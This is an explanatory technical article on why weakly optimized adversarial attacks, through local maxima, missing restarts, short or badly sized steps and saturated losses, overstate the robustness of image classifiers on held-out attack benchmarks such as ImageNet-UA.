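# How weakly optimized attacks inflate robustness scores on held-out attack types

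## What a held-out attack measures and why its score is an upper bound

An image classifier labels what a picture shows. An adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered so that the classifier gives it a wrong label, though a person would still label it correctly. The alteration can be tiny. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that labels a photograph "panda" but gives a different label to a copy that the human eye cannot tell from the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found their alterations by maximizing the network's prediction error, and the same alteration could also fool a second network trained on different pictures.

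Researchers measure how well a classifier resists such alterations by attacking it. An attack starts from a picture the classifier gets right and searches the allowed alterations for one that makes the classifier wrong. The evaluator runs the attack on a set of test pictures and reports the share that survive. A picture can survive because no allowed alteration fools the classifier, or because the search missed one that does. The reported share includes both cases, so a poor search makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

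### Adversarial training and the attacks it leaves out

A common defense is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the computation this requires by using a single-step attack. The attack computes the gradient of the loss (a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse) with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. After training on a mix of clean and altered digits, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9% of altered digits.

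Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea down as two nested problems:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the model's weights, x a picture, y its correct label, δ the alteration, S the set of allowed alterations, L the loss, and E the average over the data. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under the worst allowed alteration. In practice, each training step attacks a batch of pictures and then updates the weights using the altered pictures. Their network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, reached 46% accuracy under a many-step attack with full access to its weights.

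Most of the field has settled on Lp attacks for S. These attacks change pixel values directly, and the size of the change, measured by a standard vector norm, must stay within a budget, ε. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The L2 norm limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attack can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) still describes these two as the most widely studied. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call Lp limits a highly restricted picture of real threats and defend them mainly as a well-defined setting for research.

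Protection against one S often does not carry over to another. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) describes a case in which hardening a network against L∞ changes at first also helped against L1 changes (those limited by the sum of their absolute values), but further hardening made the network worse against them. *Learning to Verify* (2026) also warns that adversarial training may protect less when the test attack differs from the training attack. Real adversaries do switch attacks, and Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers that learned from the previous generation of ads.

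Held-out attacks are attack types that evaluators use to test a model and that its developers did not use to train or tune it. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a standard image network, after adversarial training against L∞ changes. It kept 38.9% accuracy under an L∞ attack, but only 0.7% under an attack that lays colored polygons over the picture and 1.2% under one that adds striped noise. Low scores like these are firm evidence that a model is not robust to an attack type, but high scores are much weaker evidence that it is.

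### Why a search can only overstate robustness

An attack type consists of a function A and a budget ε. The function takes a picture x and a list of numbers δ, the latent variables, and returns an altered picture. The latent variables might be a rotation angle, a field of arrows that drags each pixel somewhere else, or the intensity of each flake in an artificial snowfall. The perturbation set is everything A can produce within the budget:

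S(x) = {A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

From here on, S(x) is the set of perturbed images, whereas Mądry and colleagues used S for the set of perturbations. A plain Lp attack is the special case A(x, δ) = x + δ.

True robust accuracy gives a picture credit only if the model f classifies every member of its perturbation set correctly. Over n test pictures with correct labels yᵢ:

true = (1/n) Σᵢ min over x′ ∈ S(xᵢ) of 1[f(x′) = yᵢ]

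The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so a single alteration in S(xᵢ) that fools the system makes the minimum 0. The minimum also makes the quantity hard to compute, because S(x) usually contains far too many pictures to check one by one, and random sampling helps little. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it.

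So evaluators search instead. The search returns one candidate x̂ᵢ from each perturbation set, and the measured robust accuracy is

measured = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(x̂ᵢ) = yᵢ]

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the percentage of points for which the attack finds no adversarial example.

For each picture, the candidate x̂ᵢ is a member of S(xᵢ), so the value at x̂ᵢ cannot be smaller than the minimum over S(xᵢ). Each term of the sum in the second formula is therefore at least as large as the matching term in the first, which makes measured robust accuracy an upper bound on true robust accuracy, however good or bad the search is. The difference, measured minus true, is the optimization gap. It is zero only if the search finds a fooling alteration for every picture that has one.

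This argument holds only if the attack is valid. The candidate must lie inside S(x), because an attack that exceeds its budget can push the score below the true value. The label y must also be correct for every input in S(x), because a model that changes its prediction when the picture no longer shows the object has not made an error.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 100 unattacked pictures, and 70 of them have an alteration in their perturbation set S(x) that would fool it. Its true robust accuracy is 30%. If an evaluator's attack succeeds on only 42 of the 70, the model still classifies the other 28 correctly, along with the 30 that have no fooling alteration, so its measured robust accuracy is 58%. The optimization gap is 28 points, but the evaluator can't tell that from the score alone. A second evaluator whose attack succeeds on 65 pictures would measure 35% for the same model.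 A perfect search would give 30%, and no valid search could give a lower score.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, drew the same distinction in terms of loss and called the difference a model's "obscurity" to an attack. They then attacked several published defenses with a stronger search over the same Lp sets. One defense that filters the image before classifying it fell from 75% to 0% on ImageNet. PixelDefend, a defense for CIFAR-10, fell from 75% to below 10%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to 47%. The stronger attack can also miss adversarial examples, so a drop like PixelDefend's is only a lower bound on how much the first evaluation overstated robustness. The drop equals the full overstatement only when the score reaches 0%, because no attack can lower it further.

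We can therefore easily get a lower bound on the gap by running a second valid search over the same set and subtracting its score from the first. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% for one training method on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step attack, and 42.43% at the same budget under AutoAttack, a standard set of Lp attacks. The 50-step figure was therefore at least 8.88 points too high. Finding the most it could be off by would require a lower bound on true robustness, such as one from a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no member of S(x) changes the model's answer.

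### Projected gradient descent over latent variables

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small steps along the loss gradient and returns to the allowed set after each one. Mądry and colleagues established it for pixel changes. For latent variables, it works as follows.

1. Choose a starting point δ₀ within the budget, usually at random.
2. Produce the altered picture A(x, δₜ) and run the classifier on it.
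3. Compute the loss L(f(A(x, δₜ)), y).
4. Compute the gradient g of that loss with respect to δ, working backward through the classifier and then through A.
5. Take a step that raises the loss. With an L∞ budget the update is δₜ + η · sign(g); with an L2 budget it is δₜ + η · g/‖g‖₂. The number η is the step size.
6. If the result has left the budget, return it to the nearest allowed point. For L∞ this means clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε, and for L2 it means shrinking the whole vector until its length is ε.
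7. Go back to line 2, and stop after N steps. The picture survives if the classifier still labels the final version correctly.

Despite its name, this search has to maximize the loss when the attacker uses cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Kaufmann and colleagues write their version as a minimization, which works only if the attacker wants the loss to be small. Uesato and colleagues minimize a less common loss of this kind, the margin by which the correct class outscores the highest-scoring other class.

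The evaluator chooses the start, the step size, the number of steps, the loss and the rule for returning to the allowed set. True robust accuracy depends only on the model, the test pictures, A and ε. So as long as the candidates stay inside S(x), the evaluator's choices can change the score only by changing the optimization gap. Kaufmann and colleagues describe what PGD returns as an approximate solution, and Mądry and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst case.

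### ImageNet-UA

Kaufmann and colleagues substantially revised their 2019 paper, and the 2023 version introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests ImageNet classifiers on held-out attacks. It includes nineteen differentiable attacks outside the Lp family, eighteen of them new, and all of them run PGD over latent variables. The score uses eight core attacks. The other eleven, which include fog, motion blur and whirlpool-like warps, are for tuning defenses and for fuller evaluations.

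| Core attack | What the search adjusts | Budget (medium) | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | inputs to concentric waves laid over the picture | 0.05, L∞ | 0.005 | 80 |
| Glitch | color shifts within horizontal bars | 0.05, L∞ | 0.005 | 90 |
| JPEG | the picture's code under JPEG compression | 3/255, L∞ | 0.0024 | 80 |
| Gabor | the sparse values that generate striped noise | 0.04, L∞ | 0.0025 | 100 |
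| Kaleidoscope | the fill colors and border brightness of polygons | 0.1, L∞ | 0.005 | 90 |
| Pixel | how strongly to pixelate each block | 5, L2 | 1 | 100 |
| Elastic | a field that warps the picture | 0.25, L2 | 0.003 | 100 |
| Snow | the intensity of each snowflake | 15, L2 | 0.1 | 100 |

Kaufmann and colleagues chose one fixed step size per attack for all models after extensive sweeps. The extra attacks run for 30 to 80 steps, and the plain L∞ attack used for comparison runs for 50. Attackers get full access to the model. Defenders must let them compute gradients and must not have trained on any of the test attacks.

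To check that the attacked pictures still show what they showed before, Kaufmann and colleagues asked people to label them. The majority vote of four raters was right on 95.4% of clean pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. Accuracy was lowest for the Glitch attack, at 80.2%, with another 16% of its pictures rated as corrupted or ambiguous. So the condition that y remains the right label holds well for most of the attacks but less well for Glitch.

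The headline number, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is the plain mean of the measured robust accuracies under the eight core attacks at their medium budgets:

UA2 = (1/8) Σ over A of Acc(A, ε_A, f)

UA2 is the mean of eight upper bounds, so it is also an upper bound, and its optimization gap is the mean of the eight separate gaps. If seven searches were perfect and the eighth left a gap of 40 points, UA2 would be 5 points too high.

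The ordinary ResNet-50 shows how much the score depends on the search. It scores 55.2 when the latent variables are left unoptimized and 1.6 after PGD. The images, transformations and budgets are the same in both cases, so at least 53.6 of the original 55.2 points were optimization gap. Nobody would publish 55.2 as a worst-case score, but a search that stalls early produces a score between the two that looks just like a legitimate result.

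### Why held-out attacks are more exposed than Lp attacks

Lp evaluations have had the same problem, and researchers have spent years finding and fixing it. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which chooses its own step sizes and uses several losses, and ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference leaderboard for robust models. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* uses AutoAttack as its main measure and runs 20-step and 100-step PGD to check whether the search has converged.

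A new warp or weather attack has not had the scrutiny that L∞ PGD has. Its inventors usually choose the step size and step count using the models they have at hand, and few others run the attack afterward. A bad default can therefore persist for years, whereas L∞ PGD has enough users that someone would eventually track it down. Carlini and colleagues warn that even state-of-the-art attacks have a good chance of underperforming on a defense their designers never saw, and held-out attacks are routinely run on unfamiliar models.

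Kaufmann and colleagues note that existing robustness measures, including AutoAttack, apply almost exclusively to Lp balls. In their results, the best model on ImageNet-UA, a large DINOv2 network, had 15.3% accuracy under their L∞ PGD attack but 0.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The model's UA2 of 27.7 also relies on PGD with fixed step sizes, and there was no off-the-shelf equivalent of AutoAttack to check it.

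In principle, someone could adapt automatic step sizes to search over the latent variables δ of these attacks instead of over pixels, because δ is also confined to an Lp ball. Some held-out attacks hardly need this. Rotating and shifting a picture involves only three numbers, and Carlini and colleagues point out that an evaluator can search those by brute force, which avoids the risk of an unreliable gradient. The warp field in the Elastic attack has about 100,000 numbers for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so the evaluator has little choice but to rely on the gradient.

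## Local maxima and missing restarts

A gradient gives only the direction in which the loss rises fastest from the current point. PGD follows that direction until it reaches a local maximum, where no small step raises the loss any further. If a higher maximum lies elsewhere in the perturbation set, the attack can fail even though an allowed perturbation would have fooled the model.

Suppose an attack may rotate a picture by up to 30° in either direction. The loss has a low peak at 8°, where the model still gives the correct label a probability of 61%, and a high peak at −21°, where that probability is 2%. Between the peaks, the loss is lowest at −5°. A search that starts above −5° climbs to 8° and stays there, while one that starts below −5° reaches −21° and fools the model. Since 35° of the 60° range lies above −5°, a single run from a random start misses the failure 58% of the time. Extra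 steps don't help, because every small step away from 8° lowers the loss.

An attack can't get stuck at a poor local maximum on a concave loss surface, where a straight line joining two points on the surface never rises above it. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global one. The loss of a deep network is not concave in the latent variables, but this does little harm if all the peaks are about equally high. Mądry and colleagues found roughly this for pixel changes, but rotations and translations turned out to be very different.

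### Rotations and translations

Rotating and shifting involve only three latent variables, so a dense grid of combinations gets close to the true answer. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used this to test how well gradients do. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of about 10% of the picture's width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST (small handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels on ImageNet. They then ran three searches over the same set:

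- The gradient search started at a random point and took 200 PGD steps, each 1% of the parameter range.
- The random search drew ten combinations and kept the one on which the model did worst.
- The grid search tried 5 horizontal shifts × 5 vertical shifts × 31 angles, or 775 combinations, and counted the picture as fooled if any of them worked.

The standard models had ordinary training. The augmented models were also trained on random rotations and shifts from the same ranges, so the attack type was not held out for them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

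| Model | Unattacked | One random try | 200 gradient steps | Ten random tries | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.53 | 99.35 | 98.78 | 98.33 | 95.79 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.02 | 90.92 | 85.92 | 79.92 | 58.92 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |
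| ImageNet, augmented | 65.96 | 68.60 | 66.05 | 50.62 | 32.90 |

On the standard CIFAR-10 model, the gradient search has an optimization gap of at least 59.89 points. It does no better than a single random guess, and ten random guesses beat it by more than 42 points with a small fraction of the computation. Ten random guesses also beat it on every other model in the table.

The oddest result is for the augmented ImageNet model, which was 66.05% accurate under the gradient search and 65.96% accurate on unaltered pictures. The search was therefore slightly weaker than no attack, even though the perturbation set includes the unaltered picture (a rotation of 0° with no shift).

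The grid tests only angles 2° apart and, on ImageNet, shifts 12 pixels apart, so true robust accuracy may be a little below the last column. This hardly matters for the standard CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy could fall by at most another 2.80 points.

To see why the gradient search did so badly, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few random pictures against the angle and the horizontal shift. The surfaces had many low local maxima. On MNIST there were fewer, but there were large flat areas where the loss had almost no slope for the search to follow. The researchers also marked which angles fooled the ImageNet models on 50 random pictures. Ranges of safe angles separated the fooling ones, so a search could stop at a safe angle with fooling angles on either side. The search is unlikely to have failed for lack of steps, since 200 full steps of 1% are enough to cross the whole range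 twice.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) used the same 775-point grid in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* and confirmed that the grid finds more failures than gradient search.

### Global search

A grid search samples unpromising regions as densely as promising ones. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a more efficient search called GeoRobust. It evaluates the model at the center of the parameter space, cuts the space into thirds, and evaluates the centers of the new boxes. It then keeps dividing the boxes that could still contain the worst case, given their size and the value at their center. The method assumes that the loss has a maximum steepness, called a Lipschitz constant, but doesn't require its value. The search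 eventually divides every large box, so it can't stay at one local maximum forever.

Wang and colleagues attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 74% clean accuracy by combining rotation, shifting and scaling. GeoRobust and an extensive grid search both reduced accuracy to 46%, while random picks reduced it to 49%. With rotation alone, all three methods reduced it to 58%, so adding only a few parameters was enough for random picks to start falling behind.

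Gradient attacks can stall even when they adjust their own step size. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested one such attack, AutoAttack's APGD, on a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway. The attack could roll the picture, and it succeeded if the estimated position was off by more than 1,000 meters. On 100 test pictures, APGD did no better than random search, and it did worse than random search when the attack could also change the contrast. With rolls of up to 10° and moderate contrast changes, APGD's median error stalled at around 500 meters, while GeoRobust passed 1,000 meters within two seconds.

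Theau and Ducoffe attribute APGD's failure to local maxima. But the attack needed a differentiable stand-in for one part of the system, and they checked the stand-in by comparing its outputs with the original's, without comparing gradients. Some of the failure may therefore come from poor gradients. Whatever the cause, the result is evidence against using APGD alone on such a system.

Global search gets expensive quickly. Wang and colleagues prove that after T iterations over n parameters, GeoRobust's distance from the worst loss is below

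K · (T + 1)^(−1/n)

where K is the Lipschitz constant. To halve this bound, the evaluator needs about 2ⁿ times as many iterations. That is 8 times as many for three parameters and about a thousand times as many for ten. For a warp field with 100,000 numbers it is out of the question.

### What changes with thousands of latent variables

Most of ImageNet-UA's attacks have far too many latent variables for a grid search. When Kaufmann and colleagues used a randomized search with 1,000 forward passes per image, the model's UA2 was 74.1, but under their gradient search it was 7.2. Engstrom and colleagues had found the opposite for rotations, and an evaluator who relied on random guesses because of that result would have overstated this model's robustness by at least 66.9 points.

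Kaufmann and colleagues do not name the model, but its score of 74.1 is high even for an attack with no search. In a separate test on four other models, they left the latent variables at their random starting values, and the scores ranged from 56.4 to 74.7. Making a thousand guesses may therefore have achieved little more than a single guess would have.

Random guessing becomes much less effective as the number of latent variables grows. Near the starting point, the loss is roughly L₀ + g · δ, where g is the gradient and δ is the change in the latent variables. With an L2 budget of ε, the best δ points along g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖. A random δ of the same length raises it by ε‖g‖ times the cosine of the angle between δ and g. In three dimensions, this cosine is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the best of ten tries averages 0.82, or 82% of the maximum increase. In d dimensions,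 its typical size is 1/√d. The Elastic attack's warp field has d = 100,352, so the best of 1,000 tries averages only about 0.01.

Real losses are curved, and many attacks smooth their latent variables so that neighbors move together, which leaves fewer independent directions. The 1% figure is therefore too pessimistic for some attacks. The gradient still has an advantage, because one backward pass gives the slope for all 100,352 numbers.

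Local maxima may also be less of a problem in large spaces. A point is a local maximum only if no direction leads uphill, and with thousands of directions, at least one is more likely to. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the bumps in their loss surfaces were such an obstacle because there were so few parameters.

PGD can still get stuck when the input has many dimensions. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, yet *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) describes MNIST models on which pixel-space PGD gets stuck very often. The models were trained with two methods that take little compute and add a penalty on the network's raw class scores. A single 200-step run left the two models with 29.1% and 39.0% accuracy. With 10,000 random starts per image, the same attack with the same step size left 4.1% and 5.0%.

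### What restarts do

A restart runs the attack again from another starting point, and the evaluator counts a picture as a survivor only if it survives every run. Let pᵢ be the probability that a single random start succeeds on picture i. If the starts are independent, the picture survives k of them with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. Over n pictures,

expected share surviving k starts = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

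Suppose every image has an alteration that fools the model, so true robust accuracy is 0%. An attack run from a single starting point succeeds with probability p = 0.5 on half of the images and p = 0.02 on the rest.

| Starts | Easy half surviving | Hard half surviving | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% | 40.9% |
| 100 | 0% | 13.3% | 6.6% |

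The score fell by 33 points over the first ten starts, but the tenth lowered it only from 41.8% to 40.9%. The decline slowed because the attack had already succeeded on the easy pictures, and the hard ones take more starts. An evaluator who stops at ten starts could mistake this slowdown for convergence at around 40%.

Pictures in real test sets differ this much in how easily an attack succeeds on them. One random rotation and shift left the standard CIFAR-10 model of Engstrom and colleagues with 60.93% accuracy. If the attack were equally likely to succeed on every picture, ten tries would have reduced accuracy to 0.6093¹⁰, or 0.7%. Accuracy was 20.13% after ten tries, and the grid then fooled the model on most of the remaining pictures. Mosbach and colleagues found similar differences when they plotted the final loss of 10,000 PGD runs on each of several pictures. Nearly every run succeeds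 on some pictures, while only a few starting points lead to success on others.

If ten starts have all failed on an image, an evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a per-start success probability p above 0.26. After a hundred failures, the limit is 0.03. It is therefore risky to conclude much from a short plateau. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) attacked a CIFAR-10 model trained with one of the low-compute penalties and reported that accuracy levels off at nine restarts. Mosbach and colleagues attacked another CIFAR-10 model trained with that kind of penalty, and accuracy fell from 7.0% with one start to 1.7% with a hundred. The models and attack settings differ, so this does not refute the reported plateau, but nine restarts were too few to establish it.

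Restarts can also lower the scores of models with real robustness. One of the adversarially trained MNIST models that Mosbach and colleagues tested fell from 92.7% with one start to 88.0% with 10,000. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 model whose score fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack was lengthened to 100 steps without restarts. In an outside evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, the model scored 52.9%. That figure comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

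Restarts can't always make up for a poor search. As k grows, the score approaches the share of pictures with pᵢ = 0, which includes both pictures where no allowed alteration fools the model and pictures where such an alteration exists but the search never reaches it from any start. A better search raises pᵢ itself and can lower the score more than many restarts of a poor one. *PDPGD* (2021) reports that a single run of its new L∞ attack did better on two kinds of MNIST model than 100 restarts of an older attack called FAB.

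If a model uses randomness when it classifies and mislabels an unaltered picture 1% of the time, 100 tries will turn up at least one error on 63% of pictures without any attack. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) therefore fixes the model's random noise in advance for each attack, so that repeated tries search for a bad input rather than an unlucky draw of the noise.

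### ImageNet-UA's seed check

Kaufmann and colleagues start their attacks from random latent variables, so they checked whether the random seed affects the score. They ran two ResNet-50 models, one with standard training and one adversarially trained against L2 changes, with five seeds each. The standard deviation of UA2 was 0.1 points for the first and 0.04 for the second, and they concluded that the variation was minor.

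This shows that another lab running the benchmark once will get nearly the same number. One start per picture may still be too few, because averaging over a large test set hides almost any amount of luck on individual pictures. Suppose the result of a single start were a coin toss for every picture. Over ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, one attack's score would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/50,000), or 0.22 percentage points. If the eight attacks draw their starts independently, their mean would have a standard deviation of 0.08 points. The reported values are about that size, so the check would have looked much the same if luck had decided every result.

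If each picture had an independent 50% chance of surviving each of the five seeds, every seed would give a score very close to 50%, but only about 3% of pictures (0.5⁵) would survive all five. At the other extreme, the same pictures survive every seed, and restarts don't change the score. The five scores look equally stable in both cases. Anyone who has kept the results for each picture can distinguish the two cases without running another attack, by counting the pictures that survived all five seeds.

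The choice of models also limits the check. The standard ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 1.6, so restarts could lower it by at most 1.6 points. The adversarially trained model's score could fall by at most 13.9 points. The large DINOv2 network at the top of the benchmark was not part of the check, and its score could fall by at most 27.7 points.

Newer papers sometimes both average over runs and use random restarts. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) first averaged attack success over several runs, then repeated the PGD attacks with three random starts per input. Attack success rose on all four datasets.

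### Smooth warps

Warp attacks have far more freedom than a rotation. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced stAdv, which gives each pixel its own small arrow (Δu, Δv) saying where in the original picture to fetch its color from. The attack minimizes

L_adv + τ · L_flow

L_adv falls as the network moves toward a chosen wrong label. L_flow adds up the differences between the arrows of neighboring pixels, which keeps the warp smooth, and τ sets the balance between the two terms. Xiao and colleagues searched with L-BFGS, which also estimates how the slope changes, and they mention no restarts. They hardly needed any on undefended networks, where the attack succeeded on at least 99.95% of MNIST digits and 98.84% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

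ImageNet-UA's Elastic attack adapts stAdv to larger pictures. In the 2019 version of the benchmark, Kang, Sun and colleagues smoothed the field of arrows with a Gaussian filter 25 pixels wide and replaced the smoothness penalty with a fixed limit on the arrows before smoothing. Elastic reduces the standard ResNet-50 to 4.4% accuracy, but the large DINOv2 network keeps 42.6%, and a missed maximum could matter a great deal there. The closest Kaufmann and colleagues come to a restart study for Elastic is the five-seed check, which did not cover Elastic separately or include DINOv2.

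Some evidence suggests that warp searches favor one kind of solution. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that, whatever the value of τ, an stAdv-style attack mostly shuffles pixels within small regions where the color changes sharply and leaves the overall shape unchanged. Yet L_flow is zero when all the arrows are the same, so the attack could shift the whole picture without increasing L_flow. Shifts of up to 3 pixels are enough to reduce the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 model from 92.62% to 66.17%. Local shuffling is enough to fool undefended networks, but a model that resists it might still fail on a plain shift that the search never tried. An evaluator can guard against this by starting some runs from whole-picture shifts and small rotations that fit within the budget, and others from random fields.

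## Too few steps, badly sized steps and saturated losses

A search can fail even when the loss has only one peak. Suppose an attack has a single latent variable that ranges from −1 to 1, and the model makes a mistake only when the variable is between 0.42 and 0.46. The loss rises steadily to a peak at 0.44 and then falls. Each search starts at 0 and takes 100 uphill steps of fixed length.

| Fault | Path of the search | Loss during the run | Remedy |
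|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.001 | creeps from 0 to 0.1 | still rising at the last step | more steps, or longer ones |
| Steps of 0.1 | reaches 0.4, then alternates between 0.5 and 0.4 | bounces between two values | shorter steps |
| Gradient of exactly zero | stays at 0 | constant | a different loss |

An attack can fail because it takes too few steps, because its steps are badly sized, or because its loss is saturated. In all three cases the model still classifies the image correctly, so the accuracy figure is the same. To tell the cases apart, an evaluator has to look at how the loss changes from step to step.

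### How far the steps can reach

A search that takes N steps of length η can end up at most N · η from its starting point. To get from any point in the allowed set to any other, it needs a reach of 2ε, twice the budget. Kaufmann and colleagues' settings for the 2023 version of ImageNet-UA vary widely in how N · η compares with 2ε.

| Attack | Reach (N · η) | Medium budget ε | Reach ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|
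| Pixel | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| JPEG | 0.192 | 3/255 | 16.3 |
| Plain L∞, for comparison | 0.2 | 4/255 | 12.8 |
| Glitch | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 |
| Wood | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Gabor | 0.25 | 0.04 | 6.3 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.45 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Elastic | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Snow | 10 | 15 | 0.7 |

A Snow search that starts at the center of its allowed set can't reach the edge, and an Elastic search only just can. At the benchmark's high budgets, Snow can cover at most 0.4 of the distance to the edge and Elastic 0.6. These figures assume the usual L2 rule, which gives every step a length of η. Code that scales its steps differently could reach farther. The settings were also chosen through sweeps, which should have favored longer steps if those had worked much better, but a step size that is long enough for one model may be too short for another.

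In the 2019 version, Kang and colleagues tied the step size to the number of steps, N. For Elastic, JPEG and the plain Lp attacks they used η = ε/√N, so the steps can cover a total distance of √N · ε, or about 14 times the budget for 200 steps. For Fog, Gabor and Snow they used √(0.001/N), because the latent variables of those attacks did not scale with ε. They justified both rules by their optimal convergence rates on non-smooth convex functions. That guarantee doesn't carry over to deep networks, whose loss is not convex, but the rules are still useful because adding steps makes each step shorter while increasing the total distance. For 100 steps at the 2023 Elastic budget, the first rule would give a step size of 0.025, about eight times the benchmark's.

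### Logit pairing

The best-known case of an attack that stopped too early involves adversarial logit pairing, a defense that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018. During training, it penalizes differences between the logits (the network's raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities) for a clean image and those for its attacked copy. Its inventors claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training, under L∞ attacks with ε = 16/255 that each targeted one randomly chosen wrong class.

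In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) raised the number of PGD steps in the evaluation code from the defense's inventors from 20 to 100, and accuracy dropped sharply. They then wrote their own PGD attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. It produced the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

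The inventors replied that their 27.9% came from models they had not released, so the drop to 0.6% may compare two different networks. The comparison between 20 and 100 steps doesn't have this problem, since both runs used the same code and the same released network. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test pictures and found that the defense sometimes lowered the loss near the original picture and made the loss surface bumpier. PGD needed more steps against the defended network than against an ordinary one, but at the full budget accuracy fell to roughly 0% on both.

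Mosbach and colleagues found much the same on a logit pairing model for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 16, ten steps of size 2 left 31.8% accuracy, while 400 steps of size 4 left 10.0%. Restarts lowered this to 3.6%. On one of their MNIST models, with a budget of 76.5, the default 40 steps of size 2.55 left 70.6% accuracy, while 200 steps of size 50 left 39.0%. The default steps could change a pixel by at most 102 in total, too little to cross the allowed range of 153 (twice the budget).

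Short searches also inflate the scores of defenses that do work. Mosbach and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model scored 16.0% under ten steps of size 2 and 7.6% under 400 steps of size 4. Both comparisons change the number of steps and their size together, so they can't show the effect of either one alone. Mosbach and colleagues therefore recommend a grid search over both settings.

### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

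More steps are no use if the gradient is zero. Let zᵢ be the logit of class i and pᵢ the probability the model gives it, so that pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is −log p_y, and its gradient with respect to the latent variables is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ ∇zᵢ

With only one wrong class, w, this simplifies to

p_w (∇z_w − ∇z_y)

The bracketed term gives the attack a useful direction, toward a higher score for the wrong class and a lower score for the correct one. But it is multiplied by the probability of the wrong class, which is tiny when the model is confident.

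A small factor alone does not weaken an L∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If the logits are 12 and 0, p_w is about 0.000006, and every step still has its full length. Multiplying both logits by 10 leaves the model's answer to every picture unchanged but reduces p_w to about 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in single precision is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores p_w as zero. Every gradient entry and its sign are then zero, and the attack never leaves its starting point.

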